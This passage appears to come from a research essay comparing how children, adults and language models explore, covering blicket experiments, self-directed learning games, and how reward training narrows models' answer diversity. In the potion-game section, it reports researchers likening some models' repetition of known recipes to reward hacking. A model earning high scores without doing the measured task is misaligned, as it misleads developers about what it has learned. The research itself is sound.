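Psychologists have also attributed children's greater exploration to poor working memory. Ohio State University's *Kids’ brains are built for distraction. Sometimes that’s a good thing* (2026) describes an experiment from psychologist Vladimir Sloutsky's laboratory. Adults played a decision-making game while reporting whenever two odd numbers appeared in a row in a stream of numbers. With their memory occupied, they explored more broadly and spread their attention much as 5-year-olds do.

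Both explanations could be right, because people need memory for different purposes in different tasks. In a small game with a few payoffs, they need it to stick to the plan of choosing the best option, and their choices spread out if they lose track of that plan. In a large store, they need it to know where they have been, and they revisit the same places if they forget. If this is right, adults who had to watch for odd numbers while exploring the store should cover less of it. If they covered more, forgetting would be a poor explanation for the children's backtracking.

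Even in small games, young children's switching can be more orderly than if they were simply forgetting. *Exploration and Attention in Young Children* (Blanco and Sloutsky, 2018) reports a game in which 4- and 5-year-olds chose repeatedly among four creatures, which always gave 10, 3, 2 and 1 candies respectively. The children switched on 91% of trials, compared with the 75% expected from random choice, and tended to pick the creature they had gone longest without choosing.

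This order was easy to disrupt. When the creature that gave the least candy was colourful and looked different every time, while the others were plain stick figures, switching fell to 77%. When the colourful creature gave the most candy, it fell to 56%. *Perceptual Novelty Drives Early Exploration in a Bottom‐Up Manner* reports that a new appearance alone can increase young children's exploration, separately from uncertainty. On a toy with a spinning fan, attention might instead reduce exploration by keeping a child clicking on the same part.

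### How to separate the explanations

The free-play results don't contradict the blicket experiments. Colantonio and colleagues suggest that younger children search more broadly when adults' expectations would rule out the right answer, such as an unlikely causal rule. Children of different ages probably have similar expectations about which parts of a strange toy do something, so younger children gain no such advantage there. Gopnik could therefore be right that children consider a wider range of explanations, even if they don't try a wider range of actions.

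The choice of measure can't resolve the conflict about actions, because counting distinct options gives opposite trends in the two tasks. With the toys, both switching and the number of distinct actions rose with age. On the 64-tile grid, younger children turned over more distinct tiles than older ones. Playtime would be a worse measure, because children may spend as long on one function of a toy as on several, according to *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*.

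Rewards may explain part of the difference. Points give an older child a reason to settle on a good option, and without them she may keep looking. In *Children’s play differs from both exploring and exploiting*, American children behaved differently when experimenters told them to explore, exploit, play or do whatever they wanted. Those told to play tended to invent goals and pursue them. But a lack of points isn't enough to make older children explore more widely than younger ones, since the envelope and science tasks had none either.

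Younger children may also repeat actions because repetition helps them learn. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* proposes that people avoid uncertainty when there is too much of it overall, because their mental capacity is limited. It might make sense for a small child with a toy full of unknown parts to master one part first.

If so, children probably aren't using the strategy deliberately to save memory. *How Much Do You Remember When It's up to You?* (2026) reports that children looked at a shopping list more, and remembered less of it, when looking was easy. But this trade-off emerged at about age 5.8, and many of the children who played with the toys were younger. A child may also click on a fan again because she likes watching it spin, much as children in the zaff game seemed to enjoy setting off the machine.

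Random clicking is the least likely explanation for repetition, because a child clicking at random on a toy with ten parts would switch parts 90% of the time. Colantonio and colleagues suggest that simple toys make directed exploration easier, while large reward games overwhelm younger children, who then choose more randomly. They add that directed exploration may develop with age. Blanco and Sloutsky's results show that children already use some form of systematic exploration at 4 or 5, and *What's in the Box?* found that preschoolers consider whether exploring will tell them something useful.

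Researchers could separate these explanations by giving half the children of each age a version of the toy that displays a picture beside each part they have tried, showing what it did. If younger children repeat themselves because they forget, the pictures should make them switch more, as older children do. If they repeat an effect because they enjoy it, they should keep clicking the same part even with the pictures. Jirout and Evans came close to this test with a game that showed how often a child had chosen each topic. Children of all ages explored broadly, but the game had no version without those numbers.

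Half the children in each of these groups would also earn points, with more points for some parts than others. If points explain why the age trends differ, older children should settle on the best part when they can earn points and explore more widely than younger ones when they can't. The order of the clicks would show whether the remaining variety was random or directed. A child exploring systematically, unlike one clicking at random, should favour parts she hasn't tried for a while.

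## Children, adults and artificial agents given the same task

Some researchers have put children and machines in the same environment to compare how each searches and how well each performs. The early studies used children and simple artificial agents. Most recent studies compare language models with adults.

### Mazes and a virtual blicket machine

In *Exploring Exploration* (2020), Kosoy, Collins and colleagues had children move through mazes in DeepMind Lab, a simulated 3D world for training RL agents, using a controller with the same four movements that an agent has. Each child first explored freely, then searched the same layout for a "gummy". The least exploratory children covered about 22% of the maze in the free round and later took 95 steps on average to find the gummy. The most exploratory covered up to 71% and took 66 steps on average. Exploring may have taught them the layout,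 but children who were better with the controller would also have done better in both rounds.

In a second experiment, some children aged 4 to 6 found small rewards along the route to the goal. Early data suggested that these children explored less than the others, but did no worse when the researchers later blocked that route. Kosoy and colleagues predicted that some RL agents would never find the goal once the route was blocked, but they did not report running any agents.

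In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), Kosoy, Liu and colleagues let 85 children aged 4 and 5 experiment with an on-screen blicket machine and three objects. On average, the children lit up the machine in under 30 seconds, kept experimenting for another two or three minutes, and made about 12 tests in total. An ideal program that knows the possible rules needs about four tests. Many children still stopped without enough evidence to identify the blickets for certain. After a demonstration that showed both kinds of rule, 71% collected enough evidence, compared with 32% after an ambiguous demonstration.

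The children may have been testing ideas that the program left out. About two thirds of them tried the same objects in different orders, and more than one in six tried the machine with nothing on it. Those tests are useless for a program that already treats order as irrelevant, but they make sense for a child who doesn't know that it is. The children could also have repeated some combinations because they forgot they had tried them.

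In a companion paper, *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained RL agents from scratch on a simplified version of the machine for up to three million steps. The agents mastered the rules they had practised but did poorly on rules held back from training. There were so few possible rules, however, that the agents may have had too little to generalise from.

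The researchers also trained a network to imitate records of other agents' play. Its score, out of 3, depended mostly on how long those agents had explored before answering questions about the blickets. The network scored 0.16 when trained on random play, and 2.37 when the random play included 15 compulsory exploratory steps. It scored between 0.14 and 0.74 when trained on records from the reward-trained agents, because those agents tended to stop exploring too soon.

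Of the learners in the early studies, these agents come closest to pursuing reward from the start. But they began with none of a four-year-old's experience of objects, and that could explain their failure as easily as the early pursuit of reward could.

### Passing on knowledge and finding it out

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik concluded from such comparisons that pretraining passes on what people have written, which is mostly what they have already found out, and that to discover something nobody knows yet, a learner has to act, see what happens and revise its ideas. Children do this all the time. Language models "can summarize conventional wisdom", Yiu said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, but cannot expand or improve on it as a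 young human can.

*Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) tested LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, on classic developmental tasks and found that it did worst on causal reasoning. It scored 3.42 on the simplest gear problem, but between 0.44 and 1.12 on the blicket task with single-block and combination rules. The paper suggests that a learner may need to seek out its own evidence to learn about causes, instead of assuming the ones people mention most often.

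The argument combines two claims. One is that knowledge of something new has to come from contact with the world, which is hard to dispute. The other is that a network trained on text can't use such contact, which can be tested on later models.

### An adult's bias in language models

GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned the blicket machine into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. The model puts objects on the machine or takes them off, one at a time, for up to 32 steps, and then classifies each object as a blicket or not. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3, all of which had some reward training after pretraining. They usually found the blickets when either one alone started the machine, and did worse when both were needed.

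The combination rule isn't inherently harder to discover than the single-block rule. Suppose two of four objects are blickets. If either is enough to turn on the machine, testing each object alone identifies both. If the machine needs both, it stays off in all four tests, and any of six pairs could be right. A player who starts with single objects is therefore acting as if the single-block rule holds. Four tests are also enough for the combination rule if the player puts all four objects on and removes one at a time, putting each back before removing the next, because the machine goes off exactly when a blicket is missing. An ideal program in GX-Chen and colleagues' game accordingly needed about as many steps for one rule as for the other.

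The models had trouble both collecting evidence and interpreting it. GX-Chen and colleagues gave them observations collected by either the ideal program or GPT-4o. Every model did better on the combination rule with the ideal program's observations, but only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score. When R1 had to choose its own tests, it sometimes explored less efficiently than an agent acting at random. DeepSeek built R1 from the same pretrained network as V3, with much more RL on reasoning problems. That training may have made R1 good at drawing conclusions but not at looking for evidence.

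GX-Chen and colleagues also repeated the test that Lucas and colleagues gave to preschoolers and students. Even when given evidence for a combination rule, most models still favoured the single-block rule, as adults do but four-year-olds don't. This fits the idea that children succeed because they know little about machines, and that pretraining gives a model adult expectations. But the result doesn't show that pretraining alone caused the bias, because the researchers didn't test any model before its reward training.

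The resemblance to adults may not extend to other kinds of causal reasoning. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than 20 models with people on 11 judgements about two causes of a single effect. People typically make certain errors, such as not lowering their estimate of how likely one cause is enough after learning that the other is present. Most of the models didn't make these errors and reasoned more by fixed rules than people did.

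GX-Chen and colleagues removed the bias in the blicket game by changing the procedure. They asked the model to propose many different explanations, treat them as equally likely, choose actions that would eliminate as many as possible, and repeat. With eight objects and two rules, there are 512 possible explanations. When the model started with enough different ones, it did as well on the combination rule as on the other.

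The researchers describe this as flattening the model's prior, but the procedure also makes the model search more widely, so it can't settle whether a flatter prior or a wider search helps children. It does show that the models could propose and test the combination rule without further training, though they rarely did so on their own.

### Adults who choose their own tests

If a better way of collecting evidence helps models, it might help adults too. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave 306 adults a similar machine with four objects and called the active ones "nexioms" so that nobody would recognise the task. A third of the participants chose their own tests. In another third, each person watched the tests and results of one participant from the first group. The rest proposed tests but saw the results of a partner's tests instead.

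When the machine needed a combination, 69% of the active players identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of the observers and 12% of the proposers. The observers had the same evidence as the active players, so evidence alone doesn't explain the gap between those two groups. In the zaff experiments, children and adults learned much better from complete evidence even when somebody else had chosen it. Both findings can hold because a learner needs the right evidence and may also use it better after choosing the test herself. An active player knows why she ran each test and can keep testing until she is satisfied, and she may also just pay more attention.

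The proposers' result is harder to interpret because the procedure may have confused them. Their 12% isn't far above the 6% expected from picking one of the 16 possible sets of objects at random. A proposer who connected her own proposal with the result of a different test would draw false conclusions.

Samiei and colleagues conclude that adults' trouble with combination rules comes largely from having to watch passively, but the results from their own observers weaken this conclusion. When asked to choose between the two rules, 69% of observers correctly chose the combination rule, compared with 82% of active players. Guessing would be right half the time, and the earlier experiments with students never spelled out the two options, so the results can't be compared directly with those experiments. Still, the observers' results suggest that richer evidence and a clearer question help adults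 even when they only watch. The study included no children, so it can't show whether choosing the tests removes the gap between children and adults.

Six language models, all trained with rewards after pretraining, also played and always chose their own tests. The table shows how often each kind of player got both the rule and the objects right.

| Player | Needs both nexioms | Either nexiom is enough |
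|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 did better than the adults on the harder rule. Samiei and colleagues stress that it remained below the "top" human players, but no model could have beaten that group, which they defined as people who got everything right. GPT-5 wasn't noticeably wasteful either, averaging 10.4 tests when it succeeded on the combination rule, compared with 11.2 for successful adults. The 24 games provide less evidence about each model than 24 different games would, because they contain only six arrangements, each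 played four times with the sampling temperature at zero.

Adults as a whole averaged 9.6 tests on the combination rule. The 17 who failed must therefore have averaged about six, so they may have stopped before they had enough evidence. Similarly, in the zaff game, players who tried more blocks were more likely to find the correct rule.

No model watched somebody else's tests, so the study can't show whether models benefit from choosing their own. The earlier experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that at least some models would do better with an expert's tests.

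### Choosing what to practise

The researcher sets the goal in the blicket games, but players choose their own in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026). On each of 144 turns, a player picks one of six potions, guesses its recipe, and sees whether the guess worked. Each recipe is an ordered sequence of two or four ingredients. A guess is right about 8% of the time for a short recipe and 4% for a long one. Players then take a surprise test on all six potions and on two new ones whose recipes follow from the others.

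A player who finds one recipe and keeps brewing that potion can score well during the game but will know only one of the six potions in the test. The 175 human players, university students from an earlier experiment, mostly avoided this, although nobody paid them extra for learning recipes. They succeeded on 40% of their turns during the game and 64% in the test. They spread their choices widely, with an average entropy of 1.67 in natural-log units, about the same as an even split among 5.3 potions. The maximum for six potions is 1.79.

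Molinaro and colleagues ran five models 50 times each. Four of them, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B, had gone through reward training. The fifth, Centaur, is a language model fine-tuned to reproduce people's choices in psychology experiments.

GPT-5 and Qwen3 did better than people during the game and worse in the test, because they kept returning to familiar recipes. Claude did poorly throughout, though it improved when acrobatic moves replaced the potions. Gemini scored almost perfectly on the six potions in the test and, like many people, went through them in repeated cycles. But even Gemini spread its choices less evenly than people did. Fifty runs of the same model also varied much less than 50 students did.

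The researchers compare GPT-5's and Qwen3's behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to repeat what succeeds, but reward training by itself doesn't predict which models will keep exploring. Gemini also had reward training and learned all six recipes, while Centaur, which was fine-tuned on human choices instead of rewards, did worse than people both during the game and in the test.

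Some of the differences could depend on how the models were run. GPT-5 used its minimal reasoning setting. When the researchers prompted GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen3 to reason step by step, all three did better than people during the game, and the drop from game to test shrank for GPT-5 and Qwen3. Telling GPT-5 and Gemini to act like the human participants changed little.

On average, each person tested recipes in the on-screen order of the ingredients about 13 times. No model shared this habit. It saves people from remembering every failure, whereas a model's prompt contains all its earlier attempts. The models' lack of this habit is therefore only weak evidence that they explore badly.

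### Discovery without an assigned task

The simulated island of Cloos and colleagues is a more direct test of whether a language model can find out something nobody told it. Six of their 13 agents discovered that an object thrown in mid-jump flies much higher, because it keeps the speed of the jump. The designers didn't know their simulator allowed this. When the researchers deleted the technique from one agent's notes, the agent took 19 minutes to throw a block onto the highest peak, up from one minute.

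This counts against the claim that a network trained on text can't make use of contact with the world. The agent drew on existing knowledge, since physics textbooks explain that a moving thrower adds speed to a throw. But it hadn't learned from the text whether the rule held on this island. It predicted that throwing while falling would shorten the flight, tried it, and found that it did.

The prompt's encouragement to explore can't explain all of this, because agents built on three Claude models behaved very differently with the same prompt. When a language model rated their activities for signs of play, such as invented rules and make-believe, Opus 4.7's total score was about five times Haiku 4.5's.

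The agents also fell into learning traps. One wrote in its notes that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and had to throw them instead. It built poor towers until the researchers deleted the note. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) offers a way to measure such habits. In its version of the blicket game, a model alternates between guessing and testing for 45 turns, and the researchers compare how many of its tests conflict with its current guess and how many agree. A player in the zaff trap runs only tests that agree with its guess.

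Cloos and colleagues propose that agents play before people give them work, as something like a childhood. In their experiment, however, the models played after pretraining and reward training, and the play didn't change their weights. Even if reward training narrows a model, these models still had enough variety to invent games and run experiments, at least when the prompt encouraged it.

An island or a blicket machine is also much tidier than most of what scientists study. The games that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built for language-model agents in *CausalGame* include measurement errors, biased samples and hidden causes, which they say earlier tests of AI scientists left out. Finding two blickets among four objects doesn't show that a model can cope with these problems.

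### Why a shared task doesn't isolate training order

Giving children, adults and artificial agents the same game can show how each behaves in that game and where it fails. It can also test a remedy, as GX-Chen and colleagues did by changing the procedure without changing the model. But to isolate the effect of training order, researchers would need learners that differ only in that order, and a child and a language model differ in many other ways.

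GX-Chen and colleagues gave each model the full record of its observations before asking which objects were blickets, whereas children have to remember what they observed. The instructions also differed. Models in the text game were told to think about how to explore efficiently, while Kosoy and colleagues asked children to figure out how the machine worked. Words such as "blicket" may also distort the comparison, because the models' training text probably includes descriptions of the original experiments.

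Comparing one model with another removes some of these differences but adds others. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from different companies and differ in data, size and method of reward training. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are a better pair because they share a pretrained network. However, both had reward training, and R1 also writes long chains of reasoning before it answers.

The potion game could be a cleaner test if researchers ran the same model on it before and after reward training. If the rewards cause the repetition, the earlier version should spread its choices more evenly. But a model that doesn't understand the game might also choose evenly, without learning any of the recipes, so researchers could first give both versions the same short supervised training on the rules, using examples that favour no potion. Testing whether the order of training matters would require a third version, in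 which the rewards begin before pretraining is finished.

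## Measurements of what reward training narrows in a pretrained model

Researchers have often tested the same language model before and after reward training, using mathematics and programming problems rather than blicket or potion tasks. After reward training, the model usually answers correctly more often but tends to give a smaller range of answers. When both versions get hundreds of tries at each problem, the earlier version sometimes solves more problems.

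### How rewarded answers crowd out others

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RL method for language models, the model writes several answers to each problem. An answer's advantage measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens in correct answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, which happens two thirds of the time at a 5% success rate, the model learns nothing from the problem.

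How much a correct answer gains also depends on how often the model already gives it. On average, an update changes an option's logit, the score that softmax turns into a probability, by

Δz(a) = η p(a) A(a)

where p(a) is the option's probability, A(a) its advantage and η the learning rate. Suppose a model solves a problem by a familiar method 60% of the time, solves it by an unusual method 10% of the time, and gets it wrong 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.7, so without the division by the standard deviation, both methods have an advantage of 0.3 and the wrong answer has −0.7. But the familiar method gets six times the boost, because the model uses it six times as often. At η = 1, the probabilities become 67.5%, 9.7% and 22.8%. The unusual method has become less likely even though it earned the full reward. If small updates continue until the wrong answer is down to 1%, the unusual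 method falls to about 3%.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, worked out how such updates change entropy. Raising the logit of a likely option lowers entropy, and raising that of an unlikely option usually increases it. To be exact, a small increase in z(a) changes the entropy H at the rate −p(a)[log p(a) + H]. The average of log p is −H, so the bracket is the amount by which this option's log-probability exceeds the average. Adding up the effects of all the logit changes gives

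ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz) = −η Cov(log p, pA)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. In the example it is 0.057, so the formula predicts that entropy will fall by about 0.06 in natural-log units. Entropy falls by 0.07, because the formula is exact only for very small steps. If the unusual method had been the only correct one, the covariance would have been negative and entropy would have risen. Reward therefore narrows a model when its most probable answers are mostly right. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was higher on easier problems and stayed positive throughout training.

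Their derivation assumes that every option has its own adjustable logit, but in a real network, an update for one problem also changes the answers to others. The formula still described their training of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, well, as the measured covariance and the loss of entropy followed similar curves.

Some of the narrowing comes from a rule that keeps updates small. Many algorithms stop raising a token's probability once it has grown by a set fraction, such as 20%. A token at 80% can then reach 96% in one update, but a token at 1% can reach only 1.2%. According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this limit on increases reduces entropy, while the corresponding limit on decreases raises it.

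### Does a model trade entropy for reward?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without doing anything to protect their entropy. Entropy fell sharply at first and then drifted towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the improvement in test scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. The test score R followed entropy closely:

R = −a exp(H) + b

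The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. With a = 10 and b = 60, for example, the score is 33 at an entropy of 1, 44 at 0.5 and 50 at zero. Entropy can't go below zero, so the highest possible score under the formula is b − a. When the researchers fitted the curve to only the first 36 steps of training, it predicted the final scores of Qwen2.5 models with an average error of 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

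Any two quantities that change fast and then level off together will lie near a smooth curve, so the close fit doesn't show that models have to give up entropy to gain reward. Cui and colleagues also broke the pattern by restraining updates on the tokens with the highest covariance, which were well under 1% of the total. This kept entropy more than ten times as high as in an ordinary run that had levelled off. On the original curve, higher entropy would mean a lower score, but the average over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for the 32-billion one.

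Simply rewarding entropy, a measure of variety, could keep it stable but gave no better results than other methods. The researchers also report that models with different training data or methods have shown different patterns, so the formula isn't a general law.

A few tokens may matter so much partly because an answer has only a few points where it could go in different directions. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used 32 short pieces of mathematical text to compare Qwen3-14B before and after RL. The 10% of tokens that the original model was least certain about accounted for 70% of the total change. This is partly because the text consisted of the original model's own most likely tokens, and training could hardly make the model surer of a token when it was already 99.9% sure.

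Low entropy can also do harm after training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models with more severe entropy collapse are worse calibrated, so their confidence is a less reliable sign of whether they are right.

### Higher accuracy, fewer solvable problems

Losing entropy would do little damage if a model dropped only wrong answers. Researchers test whether it also drops correct ones by comparing pass@k before and after reward training. They look for the number of tries at which the base model, which has had no reward training, overtakes the trained one. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of tries. After RL, it solves one on 90% of tries and never solves the other. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but average pass@64 falls from about 96% to 50%. The base model overtakes the trained one at 14 tries per problem.

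Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossings in real models. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on six benchmarks, allowing up to 1,024 tries per problem. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics with images. The RL versions did better with few tries, but the starting models overtook them, typically after tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 points at 128 tries.

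With so many tries, a model may find the right number by luck. Answers on AIME, a school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. After setting aside AIME problems that were easy to guess and one unclear case, they found valid reasoning for five of six problems the base model had solved, and for four of six the RL model had solved. Luck is a less likely explanation for the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

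Comparing which problems each model solves shows more than comparing their average scores. Of 30 AIME problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one range of programming problems, the RL model solved one problem that the base model didn't, but failed four that the base model solved.

Yue and colleagues also tracked one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it trained on 2,000 competition problems. They tested it on those problems and on 821 similar ones not used in this training.

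| RL steps | Practised: pass@1 | Practised: pass@256 | New: pass@1 | New: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps brought most of the benefit on new problems and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on new problems by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points, while accuracy on the practised problems kept climbing. Stopping earlier would have avoided most of the narrowing in this run, which therefore looks largely like overtraining. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also frames the problem this way.

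The choice of algorithm made less difference. Of the six RL methods compared, Reinforce++ ended slightly ahead of the base model at 256 tries on all three problem sets. But on the 821 new problems, its lead was about five problems, which could be chance.

Distillation, by contrast, trains a model to reproduce worked answers from a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of tries. This suggests that small models can learn new methods from outside examples, and that pass@k can detect when they do.

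### Results since 2025

Verma's later result agrees with that of Yue and colleagues but adds little evidence. After 200 steps of RL on mathematics, Qwen3-14B's pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. This was a single run tested on only 30 problems, so the fall in pass@64 means the model solved 19 problems instead of 20. A model that solves a problem on 1% of tries has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries, so a difference of one problem could easily be due to luck. Verma took the result as a reason to cancel a longer run, which might have shown whether more training widens coverage.

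The same trained model lost more on AIME, where its accuracy when reasoning at length before answering fell from 45.8% to 22.2%. Verma trained another copy by adjusting a small set of added weights and keeping the original ones fixed, and it scored 46.7%. That copy trained for half as many steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of protecting the original weights, but it does show that RL on mathematics need not cause such a loss.

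Other researchers have found that RL can expand the set of problems a model solves. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Where RL Breaks*, review evidence on both sides, including studies in which models exceeded the base model's apparent limit after prolonged RL or RL with a curriculum, where problems are introduced in a chosen order, often from easy to hard. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can expand what a model solves. Wang and Chen cite other work suggesting that the limit is partly an artefact of how researchers measure it. Bansal and colleagues found that whether RL sharpens or expands a model's abilities depends on whether SFT comes before it.

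Extra training steps alone are unlikely to explain the expansion, since they made the narrowing worse in Yue and colleagues' run. ProRL, the prolonged recipe that Verma did not test, also uses a wide range of tasks and periodically resets the reference model, an earlier version of the model that training keeps it close to.

Wang and Chen's review also cites evidence that RL builds new strategies only out of skills the base model already has, which suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. Suppose a hard problem requires two skills, and the model gets each right 5% of the time, independently. It then solves the problem on 0.25% of tries, and its pass@64 is 15%. If training on easier problems lets RL raise each skill to 90%, the model solves the hard problem on 81% of tries, and its pass@64 is practically 100%. RL has then expanded what the model can solve in 64 tries, even though both skills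 came from pretraining.

More pretraining may supply a skill that is too rare for RL to find. Wang and Chen identified phrases characteristic of failed answers after RL, such as "the inverse of A", and collected pretraining passages that contained them. They trained the base model on 35 million tokens of these passages and then repeated the RL. In 10 of 11 settings, this gave better results than training on the same amount of text chosen with neutral phrases. The gains were usually small, such as 2 points on a set of grade-school problems.

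### Cooling the search during RL

Some researchers have tried to preserve variety by changing the temperature at which the model samples its practice answers. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let It Calm*, lower it within each answer. They reason that the opening tokens settle the approach, while randomness near the end mostly spoils the details. At token t, the temperature is

T(t) = max(1 + T_max − exp(t/d), T_min)

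For small models, T_max is 1.2 and T_min is 0.1. The number d, which sets how slowly the temperature falls within an answer, starts at 25 and grows by 5 with every training step because answers get longer during training. By this formula, the temperature reaches its minimum after about 19 tokens at the start of training, but only after about 390 by step 100. The high-temperature part of each answer therefore gets longer over training. A person who followed this schedule would spend more time exploring as they grew up.

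The method raised pass@16 above what fixed temperatures achieved, although on the smaller models the advantage shrank as training continued. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared it with fixed temperatures and with their own method, which adds a small network that takes the model's internal state as input and sets a temperature for each token. The reward for correct answers trains this network as well as the model. The table gives average pass@8 on three mathematics benchmarks.

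| Temperature during RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 49.9% | 59.6% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 57.7% | 68.0% |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 56.1% | 68.4% |
| Fixed at 1.2 | 59.6% | 68.2% |
| Falling from 1.2 to 0.1 | 59.7% | 68.8% |
| Chosen by the model | 61.8% | 73.5% |

Annealing barely beat a fixed temperature of 1.2. Its lead on the larger model was 0.6 points, and a single AIME problem moves this average by 1.1 points. The learned temperature did better, but most of its lead over annealing on the larger model comes from five problems in two small benchmarks. Eight tries are also too few to show whether a model has kept the rare solutions that Yue and colleagues found with hundreds of tries.

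The network learned to raise the temperature during uncertain reasoning and lower it for calculations and final answers. This pattern is closer to the strategic exploration that Somerville and colleagues saw emerge in adolescence than to exploration that simply becomes less random with age.

### Exploitation or avoidable loss

The narrowing is partly ordinary exploitation, in that the model gives fewer wrong answers, and partly a loss that better methods can reduce. For a user who reads only one answer, a rise in pass@1 from 5% to 45% outweighs a lower pass@64. The loss matters more when someone can easily check many attempts, for example with a proof checker.

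Dropping correct methods brings no such benefit, and a different update rule can avoid it. In the example, the familiar and unusual methods both always give the right answer, so a model can use either without losing reward. Cui and colleagues also analyse the natural policy gradient, which changes each logit in proportion to its advantage alone. This rule would raise both methods' logits equally, so the methods would stay in their original ratio of six to one and end at about 86% and 14% once the wrong answer had disappeared. Developers rarely use this rule for language models because it takes too much computation.

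Another option is to reward the model for a group of answers instead of each one separately, as in the methods that *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) examines. If training maximises pass@k, the benefit of a small increase in a problem's success rate p is proportional to

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

For k = 8, this is 5.6 at a success rate of 5% and less than one millionth at 90%. The model gains almost nothing by becoming more reliable on a problem it usually solves, so training concentrates on the others.

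The narrowing also differs from adults' behavior in experiments such as the Horizon Task, where adults explore more when they have a reason to. Yue and colleagues tried to restore a trained model's variety by raising its sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model then did slightly better at large k than before, but still worse than the base model. Some correct answers had apparently become so unlikely that raising the temperature didn't recover them.

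Remedies tried so far have reduced the loss, but it is less clear that any has removed it. When Yue and colleagues had the model write 32 practice answers per problem instead of 8, pass@128 improved but stayed below the base model's. That run was also shorter, which by itself would leave more variety. *It Takes 8 Tokens* (2026) describes a method that also trains on answers begun by another model. The method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 58.3% to 64.2%, and its pass@k on the 2025 AIME problems fell much less than GRPO's.

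## Training experiments that change when reward begins

The models that Yue and colleagues compared had all finished pretraining before receiving any reward, so the comparison can't show what introducing reward earlier would do. Other researchers have started RL from partly pretrained models, changed the text a model is trained on before RL, or trained on prediction and reward at the same time.

A developer can change when RL starts without changing how varied the earlier training data is or whether the model keeps predicting text during RL, though people often call all three changes "order". For example, RL can start early after varied text or after only mathematics. Similarly, the age at which someone starts work is separate from how much she has seen by then and whether she keeps studying once she has a job.

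### Why reward can't come first

RL can't reward an answer that a model never produces. An untrained network chooses almost evenly among tokens, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 it would write a particular five-token answer about once in 3 × 10²³ tries. Even at a success rate of one in 10,000, only about one in 1,250 GRPO groups of eight answers would contain a correct one. A model therefore needs some training on prediction before RL, and the question is how much it needs and what it should learn to predict.

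Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a way to measure whether a pretrained model is ready. For a budget of N tries, they compute

Cov(N) = P[π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N]

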